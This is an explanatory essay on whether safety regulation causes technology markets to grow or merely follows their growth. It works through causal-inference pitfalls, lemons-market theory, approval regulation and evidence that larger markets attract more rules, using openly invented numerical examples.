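# Does safety regulation grow technology markets or merely follow their growth?

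## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

Safety regulation means binding public rules on the safety or quality of a product or service, including approval before sale, licensing, inspection, official guarantees such as deposit insurance, and rules on what firms may do with personal data. Some technologies that are now heavily regulated, passenger flying being the usual example, grew enormously after the rules came in, which has encouraged a belief that the rules helped. The belief matters again because supporters of AI safety laws often argue that such laws would speed up the use of AI by making people trust it. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, floated AI safety rules in September 2026 on the ground that people need to trust a technology before they will rely on it (AsiaOne, *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*, 2026). In the same month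 Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that voluntary promises by AI companies are only a start and that real safety needs enforceable standards and independent oversight. Cognitive World's 2025 opinion piece *What If Regulation Made AI Better?* makes the historical argument that rules on drugs, aviation and cars built public trust, and that growth followed.

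Whether a safety rule grew a market is a causal question, so the answer depends on how many people would have used the technology without the rule, which nobody observed. Economists call this the counterfactual. The rule grew the market if actual adoption was higher than the counterfactual, and only followed the market's growth if the two were equal. If actual adoption was lower, the rule reduced adoption, even if sales rose quickly afterward.

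### What adoption is, and what it is not

Adoption means how many people or firms use a technology, and how much they use it. It is easily confused with innovation and investment. Innovation is the arrival of new or better products. Cognitive World offers the US Clean Air Act as evidence because it pushed carmakers to develop cleaner engines, but that doesn't show whether Americans bought more cars. Investment is money firms spend in the hope of later use, which may come years afterward or never.

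Cars also show how far adoption and safety can drift apart. US federal law in 1968 required carmakers to install seat belts in every vehicle except buses, and many motorists then left them unfastened. Installation was nearly complete while use was not. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that even drivers who did buckle up gave back part of the gain by driving faster. Driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking took the opposite route. Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2024), in *AI at the Wheel*, found them on about 10 percent of car models in model year 2010 and on 53 percent in 2018, with no law requiring them. Using Texas accident records, they estimate that the systems cut accidents by more than half and fatal accidents by nearly two thirds. (The 53 percent counts models on which a buyer could get the system in at least one version, so it overstates the share of drivers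 who had it.)

### Three ways a rule can move adoption

Through the trust channel, regulation raises demand by convincing buyers that a product is safer or more honest than they had believed. How much it can raise demand depends on baseline trust, meaning how much buyers already trusted the product. Where buyers already have private assurance of quality from brands, insurers, testing bodies and warranties, a public rule may add little. Maheshri and colleagues make roughly this argument against mandating driver assistance. They find that motorists already know what the systems do and are, on average, willing to pay for them, so a mandate would mostly impose the cost on people who value the systems less.

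The permission channel works whether or not buyers change their minds. A rule opens a market that the law had closed, or had left so uncertain that nobody dared to sell. In economic terms, this is an increase in supply from zero or nearly zero. Fortune (2020) described a case at NATS, Britain's sole provider of air traffic control, where the head of a project to bring AI into the work said the biggest obstacle was the absence of any AI safety regulations for aviation. That obstacle would have existed whatever passengers thought of the software.

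Compliance cost is the money, time, delay or inconvenience a rule imposes on sellers and users. Paperwork and testing make each unit more expensive to supply. A burden on users, such as an extra hour before departure, has the same effect as a fall in demand.

Sales figures show only the combined effect of trust, cost and permission to sell. Suppose a rule makes buyers willing to pay v more per unit because they trust the product, and makes each unit cost c more to supply. With straight-line demand and supply curves of steepness b and d, sales change by (v − c)/(b + d). If v and c are both $30, sales do not change. A researcher with only sales data would correctly find no net effect, but would miss both the large increase in trust and the equally large increase in cost. The price would rise by $30, so a study with good price data can do better. Asking buyers what they believe is better still,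 but few studies do it. A rise in sales after a rule doesn't prove that trust increased either, because permission alone could have produced it.

### An invented market

Suppose two neighbouring provinces, the North and the South, buy the same delivery robots at the same prices. Sales start at 100,000 a year in the North and 50,000 in the South, and both grow by 20 percent a year because the robots keep getting cheaper. At the start of year four, the North brings in a safety law. Suppose also that compliance costs reduce sales by more than any new trust increases them, so that the North's sales run 10 percent below what they would have been without the law.

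| Sales, thousands | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, no law | 50 | 60 | 72 | 86 | 104 | 124 |
| North, had there been no law | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 | 249 |
| North, with the law | 100 | 120 | 144 | 156 | 187 | 224 |
| North, with the law and a local boom | 100 | 120 | 144 | 168 | 219 | 285 |

A before-and-after comparison uses only the North, where average sales rose 56 percent, from 121,000 in the first three years to 189,000 in the next three. Yet the law had made the market a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been. The falling price is a confounder, a third factor that raises adoption at the time the rule arrives.

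Comparing the North with the South corrects this. Southern sales rose by 73 percent over the same period with no law, so Northern sales should have grown by a factor of 1.73, but they grew by a factor of only 1.56. Dividing 1.56 by 1.73 gives the law's effect as minus 10 percent, which is right. This works only if the researcher compares percentages. The North gained 67,000 sales a year and the South 44,000, so a researcher who subtracts units would conclude that the law added 23,000 sales a year, when it actually reduced them by 21,000. Without the law, the two provinces would have grown by the same percentage but not by the same number of units, and a researcher can't learn from the method itself which comparison to use.

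In another version of the example, the North legislates for a different reason. In year three a large retailer announces that it will move its northern warehouses over to robots, and the legislature acts because everyone expects a rush. Northern sales would have grown by 30 percent a year from year four without the law, which still reduces them by 10 percent. In the bottom row of the table, the before-and-after comparison now shows a rise of 85 percent, and the comparison with the South, which had been giving the right answer, shows the law *raising* sales by 7 percent. This is reverse causation: the growth of the market brought about the rule, but the growth looks like an effect of the rule. A careful reader would first check whether the two provinces had been moving together beforehand, but this would not reveal the error, since both had grown by exactly 20 percent a year until the law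 came in. The error can also run in the other direction. If a legislature acts at the height of a craze, sales will fall afterwards even without the law, and the fall will look like an effect of the law.

### Difference-in-differences and its assumptions

The comparison with the South is an example of difference-in-differences, the most common design in the social sciences for estimating cause and effect. A researcher takes the change over time in places that got a rule and subtracts the change over the same period in places that did not. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, which some states took up in 2014 and others refused. Between 2013 and 2014, yearly deaths among adults aged 20 to 64 rose by 9.3 per 100,000 in the average county of the expanding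 states and by 9.1 in the average county of the refusing states. The difference, calculated before rounding, is 0.1, or close to zero. Weighting the counties by population changes the estimate to 2.6 fewer deaths per 100,000. The paper presents these figures as a teaching example, not as the best estimate of Medicaid's effect. Estimates of adoption can also differ depending on whether they average over towns or customers.

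The subtraction is valid if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. This is the parallel trends assumption. The groups can start at different levels. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because nobody can observe how the regulated group would have changed without the rule.

The parallel trends assumption is weakest because governments choose their laws. The "no-free-lunch" result in *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) is that if a researcher assumes nothing about how places decide, parallel trends holds only if the outcome without the rule would stay constant in every place, apart from shifts common to all of them. Hardly any growing market meets that condition. The requirement is looser when the researcher knows something about how places decide. If legislatures respond only to lasting features of a place, such as its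 wealth or politics, those features cancel in the subtraction, and parallel trends holds as long as temporary shocks do not trend differently in different kinds of place. If legislatures respond to a current boom, as the North did, far less cancels.

One way around this problem is to study rules that arrived for reasons unconnected with the local market. US states with larger economies pass more legislation, which might mean that law helps growth or only that a bigger economy has more to regulate. To separate the two, Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2025), in *More Laws, More Growth?*, used the part of each state's lawmaking that follows national waves of legislation on a topic. These waves have the largest effect where a state had little law on the topic already. They found that 10 percent more legislation of this kind raised a state's yearly growth per head by about 0.15 percentage points, compared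 with an average of 3.1 percent. The technique is good, but it answers the question only indirectly, because the study covers every sort of statute, including some deregulatory ones, and measures economic growth rather than the use of any product. States also tend to copy laws that worked elsewhere, so the estimate probably overstates the benefit of legislation in general. In studies of US federal regulation, by contrast, Dawson and Seater found slower national growth as the federal rulebook lengthened, and Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto found slower growth in the industries with stricter rules.

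Anticipation can also distort the estimate. Buyers who hear that certified robots are coming next year may wait for them. Sales then dip before the law and rebound after it, so the law appears to have created demand that it only postponed. If sellers rush out old stock before the deadline, sales rise before the law and fall after it, so the law appears to have reduced demand. Baker and colleagues advise treating the announcement as the start of the rule wherever the announcement changed behaviour. Researchers can also ask how wrong the assumptions would have to be before a finding no longer holds. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) does this for the no-anticipation and parallel-trends assumptions together, by setting limits on how large each violation could be.

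Spillovers occur when a rule in one place changes what happens nearby. The kind that matters most for adoption is diversion, in which customers move from sellers the rule doesn't cover to sellers it does. If 10,000 southerners switch to buying their robots in the North because northern robots now carry a safety certificate, northern sales rise by 10,000, southern sales fall by 10,000, and a difference-in-differences estimate gives an effect of 20,000, even though total sales have not changed. Cognitive World's remark that companies meeting the US drug regulator's standards for AI medical devices enjoy faster adoption doesn't show that regulation grows the market, since those companies could be taking customers from rivals.

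### Rules that arrive in waves

Many older studies of regulation use a staggered rollout, in which a rule takes effect on different dates in different states. Coincidence is then a less likely explanation for the results, because it would have to recur on many different dates. In *How much should we trust staggered difference-in-differences estimates?*, Baker, Larcker and Wang (2022) counted 744 difference-in-differences papers published in ten leading finance and accounting journals between 2000 and 2019, of which 407 used staggered dates. The standard way to analyse such data was two-way fixed effects, a single regression that adjusts for each place and each year.

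Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that the estimate from that regression is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two periods. Some of those comparisons use places that already have the rule as controls for places that are just getting it. This causes no problem if the rule's effect appears at once and then stays constant, but it can bias the estimate if the effect grows. Suppose two towns would have flat sales without a law, and the law raises annual sales above that level by 5 in its first year and 15 in its second. The early town gets the law in year two and the late town in year three. Between those years, the late town's sales rise by 5 and the early town's by 10. The regression uses the early town as a control because its legal position did not change in that interval. This comparison therefore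 puts the effect of the late town's law at 5 minus 10, a loss of 5, even though the law raised sales in both towns.

This problem matters especially for trust, which presumably grows with experience. If the trust channel works as its supporters say, the standard regression would tend to understate its effect and could even make it look negative. The regression would overstate an effect that fades. Baker, Larcker and Wang showed that the estimate can have the wrong sign even when the researcher assigns the law at random. They then re-ran two published studies, one on US bank deregulation and one on reforms of company boards around the world, using newer methods that never use already regulated places as a comparison. The new estimates often did not support the original claims.

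A larger re-analysis gives less cause for concern than those two studies. In *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 49 articles from three leading political science journals with six of the newer methods. Most results kept their direction. In three cases at least one new method gave the opposite sign, and only one of those reversals was statistically significant. They were more troubled that most of the studies had too little data to rule out a modest failure of parallel trends as the whole explanation of the finding. Choosing the right modern method does not settle the matter either. *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies* (2026) put the competing methods through placebo tests, which look for effects where no policy changed. No method was the most accurate everywhere, and accuracy varied at least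 as much between states as between methods. An older study of staggered adoption therefore deserves some suspicion, and more if nearly every place in it eventually adopted the rule, but not outright rejection.

### Five questions for any study

1. Comparison group: who stands in for the market without the rule? Did that group move in step with the regulated one beforehand, and in units or in percentages? In a staggered study, do places that already had the rule serve as the yardstick?
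2. Timing: did adoption turn when the rule took effect, when legislators announced it, or before either?
3. Rival causes: was the product also getting cheaper or better, and did the boom itself prompt the law?
4. Whole market or diversion: did total use rise, or only the sales of the covered firms and places?
5. Trust: did anyone measure what buyers believed, before and after? If the authors infer trust from sales, permission could explain the same rise.

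## The view that safety rules create markets

Some scholars think that safety rules can create markets, and that most disputes about regulation are therefore wrong to start from an existing market and ask what a rule does to it. If buyers cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one, they may stay away altogether, leaving no market for the rule to burden. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, makes the boldest version of this argument in *Confidence Games* (2010), writing that regulation "in some sense creates the very possibility of marketplaces". He is thinking mainly of medicines, which companies may not sell in the US or the EU until a public agency has judged the evidence on them. He calls this approval regulation, in which the state grants the right to sell at its own discretion, and only after a submission process in which the producer may test the product. He treats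 other rules on who may enter a market as special cases of approval regulation.

The economics behind this view goes back to a 1970 paper about used cars.

### Akerlof's used cars

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagined a used-car market with two groups of people. The first group owns all the cars, whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and values each car at its quality. The second group owns no cars and values each one at one and a half times its quality. Every car is therefore worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so if everyone could see quality and the buyers had enough money, every car would be sold.

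Now suppose that only the owners know how good their cars are. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 want to sell, so the average quality of the cars on offer is 0.5. A buyer values the average car at 0.75 and won't pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best quarter of those cars withdraw them, the average falls to 0.375, and a buyer values the average car at 0.56. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer, so no cars sell.

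Nobody in this example gets cheated, because nobody buys anything. The loss consists entirely of sales that would have benefited both sides but never took place. Akerlof thought people underrate this kind of loss. In his account, the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business that dishonest sellers drive out as well as the money that cheated customers lose.

Akerlof's real-world case was medical insurance for older Americans. When an insurer raises its premium to cover the risk, the healthiest customers leave first, the remaining customers cost more on average, and there may be no premium at which the insurer breaks even. A 1956 survey of 2,809 families found that 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31 percent of those over 65 did. These figures fit the theory but don't prove it, since people who retire also lose the group cover that came with their job,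 which was then the most common kind. Akerlof took the insurers' problem as an argument for Medicare, the US public insurance programme for the elderly, because private companies might be unable to sell policies without losing money even if everyone were willing to pay the expected cost of their own care.

His remedies include guarantees, brand names and chain restaurants as well as licensing. He did not conclude that every such market needs state intervention.

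### Leland's minimum standard

If bad cars keep good ones off the market, banning the worst cars might bring the good ones back. The economist Hayne Leland worked out this idea in his 1979 paper *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, and the blog Healthcare Economist explains the algebra using doctors as the example. Doctors differ in skill, and the better ones could earn more doing something else. Patients can't tell them apart, so all doctors charge the same fee, which reflects their average quality. The most skilled find the fee too low and leave. A good doctor who stays raises what patients will pay every doctor but collects only the common fee, so too few good doctors stay. Leland showed that a minimum standard can make society better off in some cases, although it is not generally the ideal remedy. It helps most when buyers care a lot about quality and don't cut back much when prices rise,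 and when quality is cheap to provide.

This result concerns welfare, which a standard can raise even while the market shrinks. A standard removes the lowest-quality sellers and attracts better ones by raising the fee that buyers will pay. The market grows only if more sellers join than leave. Adding a minimum standard to Akerlof's used-car model can make the market grow or shrink.

Suppose that inspectors scrap every car of quality below 0.2, that the inspections cost nothing, and that buyers have plenty of money. At a price of 0.6, owners will sell every car with quality between 0.2 and 0.6. Those cars average 0.4, which makes them worth 0.6 to a buyer, so buyers will pay that price. Scrapping the worst tenth of the cars has created a market in which a fifth of the original stock changes hands. Stricter standards enlarge the market until inspectors scrap everything below two thirds. At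 that point every remaining car sells, which is two thirds of the original stock. Any stricter standard only removes cars that people would have bought, and a standard of 1.5 shrinks the market to a quarter of the original stock.

Leland warned that an industry that writes its own standards will probably set them too high. Its members gain when a strict standard keeps out competitors, because those who remain can charge more. This is a problem in practice for the view that safety rules create markets, because the people who know enough to write a technical standard often already work in the trade.

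Later theorists have narrowed the argument further. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger agreed with Leland that the lemons problem is general, but found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. If suppliers' opportunity costs fall instead of rising, Leland's case no longer holds in general, so a lemons problem alone is not enough to justify licensing. Metzger also reads Leland as concluding that unregulated markets supply too much output as well as too little quality. A standard that corrected both problems could reduce sales.

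*Optimal Regulation in the Presence of Reputation Concerns* (2015) treats quality as something firms choose to invest in. If buyers never find out which firms invested, no firm does, and the market shuts down. If buyers learn over time, some firms invest to earn a good reputation. A tax on entry strengthens that incentive and raises welfare, despite its effects on prices and total production. The theory therefore also supports restricting entry, but it does not imply that people will buy more.

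### How a veto can produce confidence

Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, argue that people will buy more under approval regulation. They wrote after the financial crisis of 2008, when Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, was proposing a public commission to vet mortgages and credit cards for safety, the way regulators vet toasters. The fuller working version, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), opens with Warren's hope that customers would enter the market "confident that the products they purchase meet minimum safety standards". In their model, a regulator can create that confidence even without making the products much safer.

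In the model, a firm and a regulator are both unsure how good a new product is, but the firm has the better estimate. The firm can run up to two experiments, each of which costs money and has a public result, either success or failure. It can then withdraw the product or submit it to the regulator, who approves or rejects it. The firm and the regulator disagree only in that the regulator demands a higher expected quality.

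As an invented example, suppose the firm's knowledge is equivalent to ten past trials of the product, with four successes if the product is the better type and three if it is the weaker type. The regulator will approve only an expected success rate above 0.41, so neither type qualifies yet, at 0.40 and 0.30. One public success raises the better type to five in eleven, or 0.45, and the weaker type only to 0.36. The regulator would now like to approve one type and refuse the other but cannot tell them apart. If the weaker type seems likely enough, the regulator turns down at least some products with only one success, and many firms have to run a second trial. A second success would put even the weaker type just above the threshold, at five in twelve. The regulator still mistakenly rejects some products of the better type and approves some of the weaker.

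Without the regulator, the firm in the model would have sold the product at once, because it gains from every sale and every test costs money. The regulator's power to refuse approval therefore produces evidence that would not otherwise exist. In the example, a second trial with the opposite result leaves the better type with an expected quality of 0.42, barely above the initial 0.40, but the variance, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate, falls by about a seventh. Carpenter and colleagues add up many such contests and show that the approved products, taken together, are less risky than unregulated products would have been.

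In the second half of the model, each buyer uses one product at a time, learns from experience how good it is, and decides when to try another. Returning to an abandoned product carries a penalty. Buyers are therefore more willing to start using approved products and move faster to better ones, even if an unregulated rival looks slightly better at first. They also respond more to price. In an unregulated market, a buyer stays with an expensive product for fear that a cheaper one might turn out to be bad, and approval reduces that fear.

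Four assumptions carry much of the weight.

- The firm has no reason to test unless the regulator demands it, because the model separates its decision from the reactions of buyers. Real firms sometimes test in order to win over customers, so the model probably overstates how much evidence a regulator adds.
- The reaction of buyers to uncertainty is open to question. In the textbook version of this kind of choice, uncertainty makes an untried product *more* attractive to someone who is indifferent to risk, because that person can drop a bad product and keep a good one. Carpenter and colleagues get the opposite result from buyers who are indifferent to risk but pay a penalty for going back, and it is not obvious that the penalty is enough to reverse the textbook answer. The conclusion is much safer for buyers who dislike risk, which must include most people choosing a medicine.
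- Price is fixed. The model therefore covers the gain in trust and leaves out the compliance cost that sellers would pass on to buyers.
- Buyers see the test results and believe the regulator. Carpenter and colleagues say plainly that the gain in confidence disappears if people think the regulator is a dupe of the firm or in league with it.

Safety rules may reduce choice as well as raise prices. Grennan and Town, who study medical devices, describe a trade-off in which testing provides information that reduces uncertainty, but leaves buyers with fewer products because it delays entry and makes it more expensive. Carpenter replies that fewer products need not mean less innovation, because removing bad products makes room for good new ones. He also thinks that official cost-benefit studies are biased against regulation. In *Accounting for Financial Innovation and Borrower Confidence in Financial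 Rule Making* (2014), he proposes that they include the rate of innovation and buyers' beliefs about future products. This is a fair proposal, although those beliefs are probably very hard to measure.

### Carpenter's critical test

In *Approval Regulation*, a set of 2009 lecture slides, Carpenter proposes a "critical test": whether consumption expands or contracts after a rule on entry or quality is introduced. Libertarian critics expect entry rules to restrict supply, raising prices and reducing consumption. If the model is right, Carpenter writes, the dominant effect is instead to expand demand, and prices may still rise, but partly because confident buyers are willing to pay more. He thought the model passed the test in Marc Law's study of early American food laws, hoped to learn more from the US removal of ineffective drugs in the 1960s and 1970s, and thought it too early to say whether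 drug approval in general raised use.

The theory could fail this test, and its critics can accept the test because they predict the opposite result. But as worded, the test is too easy to pass, because it compares consumption with its earlier level instead of with what consumption would have been without the rule. Failing it would not refute the whole theory either, since a rule can increase trust and still have costs that outweigh that gain.

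### When added trust is worth the added cost

In a simple example, buyers value a product at 100 if it is good and at minus 50 if it is bad, perhaps because a bad one injures them. They cannot tell good units from bad ones before they buy. Each unit costs 40 to supply. A safety rule would remove 80 percent of the bad units and add 15 to the cost of each remaining unit.

Suppose first that half the units are good. A buyer gains 100 from a good unit and loses 50 from a bad one, so the average unit is worth 25. Each unit costs 40, so there is no market. The rule leaves 50 good units and 10 bad ones out of every original hundred, which raises the average value to 75. Even though the rule also raises the cost to 55, the product is worth selling for the first time.

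Now suppose that 95 percent of the units are good before the rule. The rule raises the average unit's value to buyers from 92.5 to 98.4, a gain of 5.9 (v in the previous section's notation), but adds 15 in cost (c). Buyers normally differ in how much they want the product, so some who would have bought it at the old price drop out, and sales fall.

| Good units before the rule | Value without the rule | Value with the rule | Gain in value | Effect of the rule |
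|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −20 | 33.3 | 53.3 | No market either way |
| 50% | 25 | 75 | 50 | Creates a market |
| 75% | 62.5 | 90.6 | 28.1 | Enlarges the market |
| 95% | 92.5 | 98.4 | 5.9 | Shrinks the market |

With these numbers, the rule creates a market when between about 32 and 60 percent of units would have been good without it. Between 60 and 87 percent, a market already exists and the rule enlarges it. Above 87 percent, the rule shrinks it. The same rule at the same cost can therefore increase or reduce adoption, depending on how much people trusted the product beforehand. If the rule added a cost of 5 instead of 15, it would slightly enlarge even the market in which 95 percent of units were good.

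When only a fifth of the units are good, the rule adds more value than in any other row of the table but still produces no sales. Supporters of regulation sometimes suggest that a safety law does more for adoption when people trust the technology less, which is true only if the law raises trust enough for people to start buying.

Buyers act on their beliefs about quality, which may be wrong. If 95 percent of units are good but buyers believe that only half are, the rule has few bad units to remove, yet it raises the value they expect per unit from 25 to 75 and a market appears. Carpenter and colleagues have this case in mind when they argue that consumption can rise even if quality barely changes. If instead only half the units are good but buyers believe that 95 percent are, they have been paying more than 25 for a product worth 25. The rule triples the product's real value, but buyers perceive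 an improvement of only 5.9 against a cost increase of 15, so sales fall. Such a rule would be well worth having, but it would look like a failure if judged by adoption.

### What this view predicts that the others do not

The first prediction is that a rule raises use most where trust was low, but not too low for a rule to help. If rules merely follow markets that were growing anyway, they should have no effect on use, whatever the level of trust beforehand. If rules mainly impose costs, the loss of customers should depend on the size of those costs.

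Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for diseases other than the one for which the Food and Drug Administration approved it (off-label use). When the agency later approves one of those other uses, doctors could already legally prescribe the drug for it, so legal permission can explain little of any rise in use that follows. Berger, Chandra and Garthwaite (2026), in *The Market-Expanding Role of Regulatory Approval in Medicine*, found that such approvals raised the drug's use in the newly approved disease by 25 percent within a year. The increase was larger where off-label use had been small, and later approvals in the same disease added less, as the baseline-trust argument predicts. An earlier version, *Regulatory Approval and Expanded Market Size* (2021), reported that the growth came with approval, not with the start of clinical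 trials, and was larger when the new use was in a different disease area from the drug's previous ones.

Berger and colleagues attribute the increase to higher demand, not to insurers easing their restrictions. Another possible explanation is that approval frees the manufacturer to promote the new use, which US rules otherwise restrict, so sales representatives may have produced some of the 25 percent. Some of the increase may also have replaced use of rival drugs for the same disease, in which case the total number of patients taking medicine rose by less. Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that approval is only ever an obstacle, since doctors already had the drug and could legally prescribe it for the new use.

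A second prediction concerns prices. If the trust channel dominates, use and price should both rise, because buyers want the product more. If compliance costs dominate, the price should rise and use should fall. If the rule merely coincided with technical progress in manufacturing, use should rise while the price falls, as happened with the delivery robots in the previous section. Higher use at a higher price is only suggestive evidence of the trust channel, because rising incomes or a better product would also raise both.

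The third prediction is about which products people buy. If approval makes unfamiliar products less risky to buy, customers should switch faster to better products and to the cheaper of two equally good ones. Unknown firms should gain more than established brands, which buyers already trusted. A rule that only raises costs gives no reason to expect these shifts, and may favour established firms because they can spread the expense over more sales. The shifts could happen without changing total consumption, so a study that counts only total sales would miss them.

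## The view that safety rules follow markets

In one version of the delivery-robot example, the North's legislature passed its safety law because everyone expected a rush of sales. Some economists think this is the usual order of events. A small market produces few accidents and few lawsuits, and most voters have never heard of it. Once the market is large, injured customers want rules and politicians can win votes by supplying them. If so, we should expect governments to regulate large industries such as aviation heavily, and we can learn little from their rules about how those industries became large.

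A legislature might regulate a market because it is booming, and the regulation might then make the market grow faster still. Evidence that growth brings regulation therefore makes before-and-after comparisons less reliable, but it doesn't show that regulation has no effect.

### The fixed cost of making a rule

Mulligan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation*, start from the fixed costs of regulation. Someone has to draft the rule, assemble a majority for it, set up an office and hire people to catch violators. Much of this costs the same whether the rule covers a thousand people or a million. They took the idea from the economist Harold Demsetz, who argued in 1967 that Indigenous people around Quebec began to enforce ownership of land in about 1700 because the fur trade had become valuable enough to justify the effort.

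In the model, rules exist to settle disputes, such as those between an injured worker and an employer. Let N be the number of people a rule would affect and f the number of disputes per person. Let g be the gain from having a rule for each dispute, after subtracting the cost of handling that dispute under the rule, and let F be the fixed cost. The place adopts the rule if

N × f × g > F

The gain in this model is the rule's political value, which may differ from its value to society because people who don't vote may count for little. The model therefore fits both the view that rules protect the public and the view that they serve lobbies.

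In the delivery robot example, N is the number of robots sold each year. Suppose that one robot in a hundred causes a dispute, that a rule brings a benefit of $100 per dispute, and that the rule has a fixed cost of $160,000 a year. The rule is then worth having once annual sales pass 160,000. With the same starting sales and growth as in the earlier example, the North legislates in year four and the South in year eight. In both provinces, the law follows years of rapid growth, and sales are much higher after it than before, even though the law has no effect on sales.

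If the South can copy the North's statute, its fixed cost falls. With a fixed cost of $100,000 a year, it would legislate in year five, when its market is only 104,000 robots. Mulligan and Shleifer therefore expect rules to start in large places and spread to small ones before the small ones have grown to the same size.

They also work out how the total amount of regulation grows with population. If a few kinds of dispute are very common and many are rare, as is often true of the sizes of cities and firms, the number of kinds of activity a state regulates grows roughly with the square root of its population. A state with four times as many people would regulate about twice as many kinds.

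### Large states regulate more, and earlier

To test this, Mulligan and Shleifer measured the statutes of 37 US states in kilobytes. A state with 10 percent more people had about 3 percent more law. Among the larger states the figure was 4.6 percent, close to the 5 percent that the square-root pattern implies. Illinois, with twice Indiana's population, had 40 percent more statute text, including a Peephole Installation Act and detailed provisions on dog fighting.

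Income per head made no significant difference. This complicates the broader claim that growth brings regulation, because growth usually makes people richer as well as more numerous. Mulligan and Shleifer suggest that higher wages raise the cost of staffing a regulator as fast as they raise the benefits. That is possible, but it means their evidence is more about population than prosperity.

The dates when states adopted particular laws are more useful for judging which came first. Across 37 occupations that states came to license, the ten largest states were about five years ahead of the ten smallest in the middle of the period. The large states had on average fifteen times the population of the small ones in 1910, so the small ones can't have caught up in five years. Copying is a better explanation for why the small states followed so soon. Populous states were also earlier to regulate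 the telegraph, around 1850, and to limit women's working hours.

In their licensing test, Mulligan and Shleifer used state population rather than the number of people in the occupation, partly because licensing can change how many people practise a trade but hardly changes how many live in the state. Using population makes the test less direct, because a populous state is not necessarily one where the licensed trade had been growing. For workers' compensation, which pays people injured at work, they used the number of miners in each state. Wyoming ranked 47th of 48 states in population but 29th in miners. States with more miners tended to pass compensation laws earlier, but the correlation was weak and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

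Later work repeated the comparison by counting restrictive words ("shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited") in state agencies' rules. *Larger Polities Are More Regulated* (Bailey, Broughel and McLaughlin, 2020) estimates that a 10 percent larger population goes with 2.2 to 3.3 percent more regulation. That compounds to about 16 to 25 percent more regulation when a state's population doubles, slightly less than the 22 to 33 percent the paper reports. The lower estimate comes from the version that adjusts for the most differences between states, and it is only marginally significant. The pattern breaks down between countries. Australia has fewer people than Canada but nearly twice as many federal restrictions.

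### Large industries within a state

Population is a crude measure of market size. *Industry Size and Regulation* (Law and McLaughlin, 2021) compared 81 industries in 44 states and the District of Columbia, using the number of people each industry employed in a state in 2019 and the number of restrictions that probably applied to it there in 2020, as estimated by a machine-learning program.

An industry with 10 percent more workers had 1.9 percent more restrictions. Part of this gap arises because some states regulate everything more, and part because some industries, such as chemicals, face more rules in every state. After controlling for both, the figure fell to 0.5 percent. At that rate, an industry twice as large would have only 3 or 4 percent more restrictions. The relation holds across several measures of size, but most of the variation in regulation comes from differences between industries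 that are unrelated to their size in a particular state.

There are several possible reasons for the link:

- Fixed costs: regulating hospitals takes different staff and expertise from regulating refineries, and a state may not bother until the industry is large enough.
- Political salience: voters notice large industries, so politicians gain more by regulating them.
- Rent extraction: politicians may threaten or impose rules in order to obtain support or money from the industry, and a large industry has more to give.
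- Harm: a larger industry may simply cause more damage. However, the number of restrictions did not correlate with workplace accidents or toxic emissions, which makes this explanation less likely.

Law and McLaughlin favour the fixed-cost explanation but say they can't rule out the alternatives. They found no link between regulation and the size of an industry's workplaces, or the share of its workers in large ones. This counts against the theory that a few big firms obtain the rules they want.

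The study can't establish direction either, because it compares many places at a single time. Suppose chemical plants in Texas have more workers and more rules than those in Maine. Texas may have regulated the plants because there were many of them, or clear rules may have attracted firms, or cheap oil may have brought the plants while an unrelated political tradition produced the rules. Using employment from 2019 and rules from 2020 doesn't help, since most of the rules had accumulated over decades. A direct test would follow each industry over time and check whether it grew before or after its rules multiplied.

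### Large firms and the courts

In *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003), the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argue that growth brings regulation for a different reason. In the nineteenth-century US, people injured by a product or a railway mostly had to sue. Industrialisation then created corporations rich enough to influence judges or outlast any opponent in court. Between the late 1880s and the First World War, Americans came to rely less on private lawsuits and more on regulators, whom Glaeser and Shleifer thought harder to subvert in some circumstances. In related work, they argued that a regulator can enforce a clear rule, such as a fixed safety requirement, more easily than a court can decide whether someone was careless.

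In this account, growth matters because it makes firms powerful. Regulation could still enlarge the market, since a regulator might restore the trust of customers who could no longer rely on the courts. Law and McLaughlin's finding on workplace size doesn't refute this account, because a giant company can have many small workplaces and the relevant change happened more than a century before their data.

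### Benefits that growth would have brought anyway

Peltzman, who thought that drivers in seat belts drove faster, goes further and argues that growth often brings the benefits that people credit to regulation. Brookings' *Regulation and the Natural Progress of Opulence* (2004) describes the lecture in which he made this argument, using examples from car safety, employment, pollution and medicines. His fuller version, *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations* (2007), explains that people often change their behaviour in ways that offset a rule, and that unregulated progress often delivers the rule's intended benefits, though "more slowly and quietly".

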